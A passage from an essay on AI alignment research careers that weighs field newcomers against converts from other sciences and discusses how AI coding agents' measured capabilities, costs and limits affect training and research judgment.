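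That calculation values a year of work equally in both cases, but a year is probably worth more if time is short, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. If work in the short case counts three times as much, the convert leads 6.4 to 5.8 at even odds. The choice is close for anyone who takes both forecasts seriously, and it depends less on the date than on how much extra weight to give work in the short case.

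### What the agents can already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents affect its research. According to The Rundown AI, in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from better delegation.

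The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

METR's tests give much longer times. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes in half its attempts, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly a hundredfold during a newcomer's two years of learning. Even if the pace halved, the job would be very different by the end of the training.

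AI agents are much weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is in choosing a research direction.

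### Are beginners losing their work or gaining a team?

Some people conclude that AI makes beginners less valuable. Supervisors typically give new fellows well-defined tasks that take a few hours or days, and agents are improving fastest at such tasks. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. The survey doesn't show which colleagues they would give up, but a team leader would probably not start with the people who choose the research problems.

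Beginners can't count on being cheaper than agents, either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. That is roughly $420 for eight hours of agent time, compared with $770 a day for an Anthropic fellow before computing costs. Both agents and fellows can spend some of that time unproductively.

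The opposite view is that a beginner with agents can now do what once required a team. A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives this some support. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

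This is good evidence that better tools make people faster at a task with a clear score. But METR compared two models, so the result is weak evidence on whether a beginner gains more than an expert. The task also came with its goal set. Much of a senior researcher's contribution is deciding what to work on and noticing when a good-looking result means nothing, and OpenAI's agents did little of that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they rarely did high-level planning between January and August. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

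The human edge in research ideas could shrink quickly. OpenAI's researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge would last.

In the model, a speed-up makes little difference unless it helps one group more than the other. If agents multiply everyone's output by METR's figure of 1.8, newcomers catch up with converts after 7.1 years instead of 7.5. They catch up after 3.3 years if only newcomers gain, and never if only converts gain.

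Present evidence leans towards scientists who move in from other fields, at least those with good research judgment. AI agents can write the machine-learning code that held back many PIBBSS fellows who came from other sciences, so a physicist with a good idea can now test it without first becoming a competent engineer. A beginner can use the same agents to run as many experiments, but is worse at judging which are worth running. The physicist's advantage is smaller than it looks, because they developed their judgment in physics, and agents are little help in deciding whether an experiment is relevant to alignment.

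Checking results also takes expertise. In October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. As agents produce more results, the field will need more people who can find such mistakes, and mathematicians can do that as soon as they enter the field.

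Newcomers might gain more from agents as teachers than as assistants. If agents halved the learning time of both groups, newcomers would catch up after 4.3 years instead of 7.5, because they have more to learn. METR's pilot can't show whether this happens, since it measured how fast a program ran and not what the participants understood afterwards. Beginners may even learn more slowly, because agents now do the routine tasks that earlier researchers practised on. A training programme could ask fellows to predict an experiment's result before an agent runs it, and to find the errors in the agent's report. Both exercises take mentors' time, which is a cost in the model and which agents can't yet replace.
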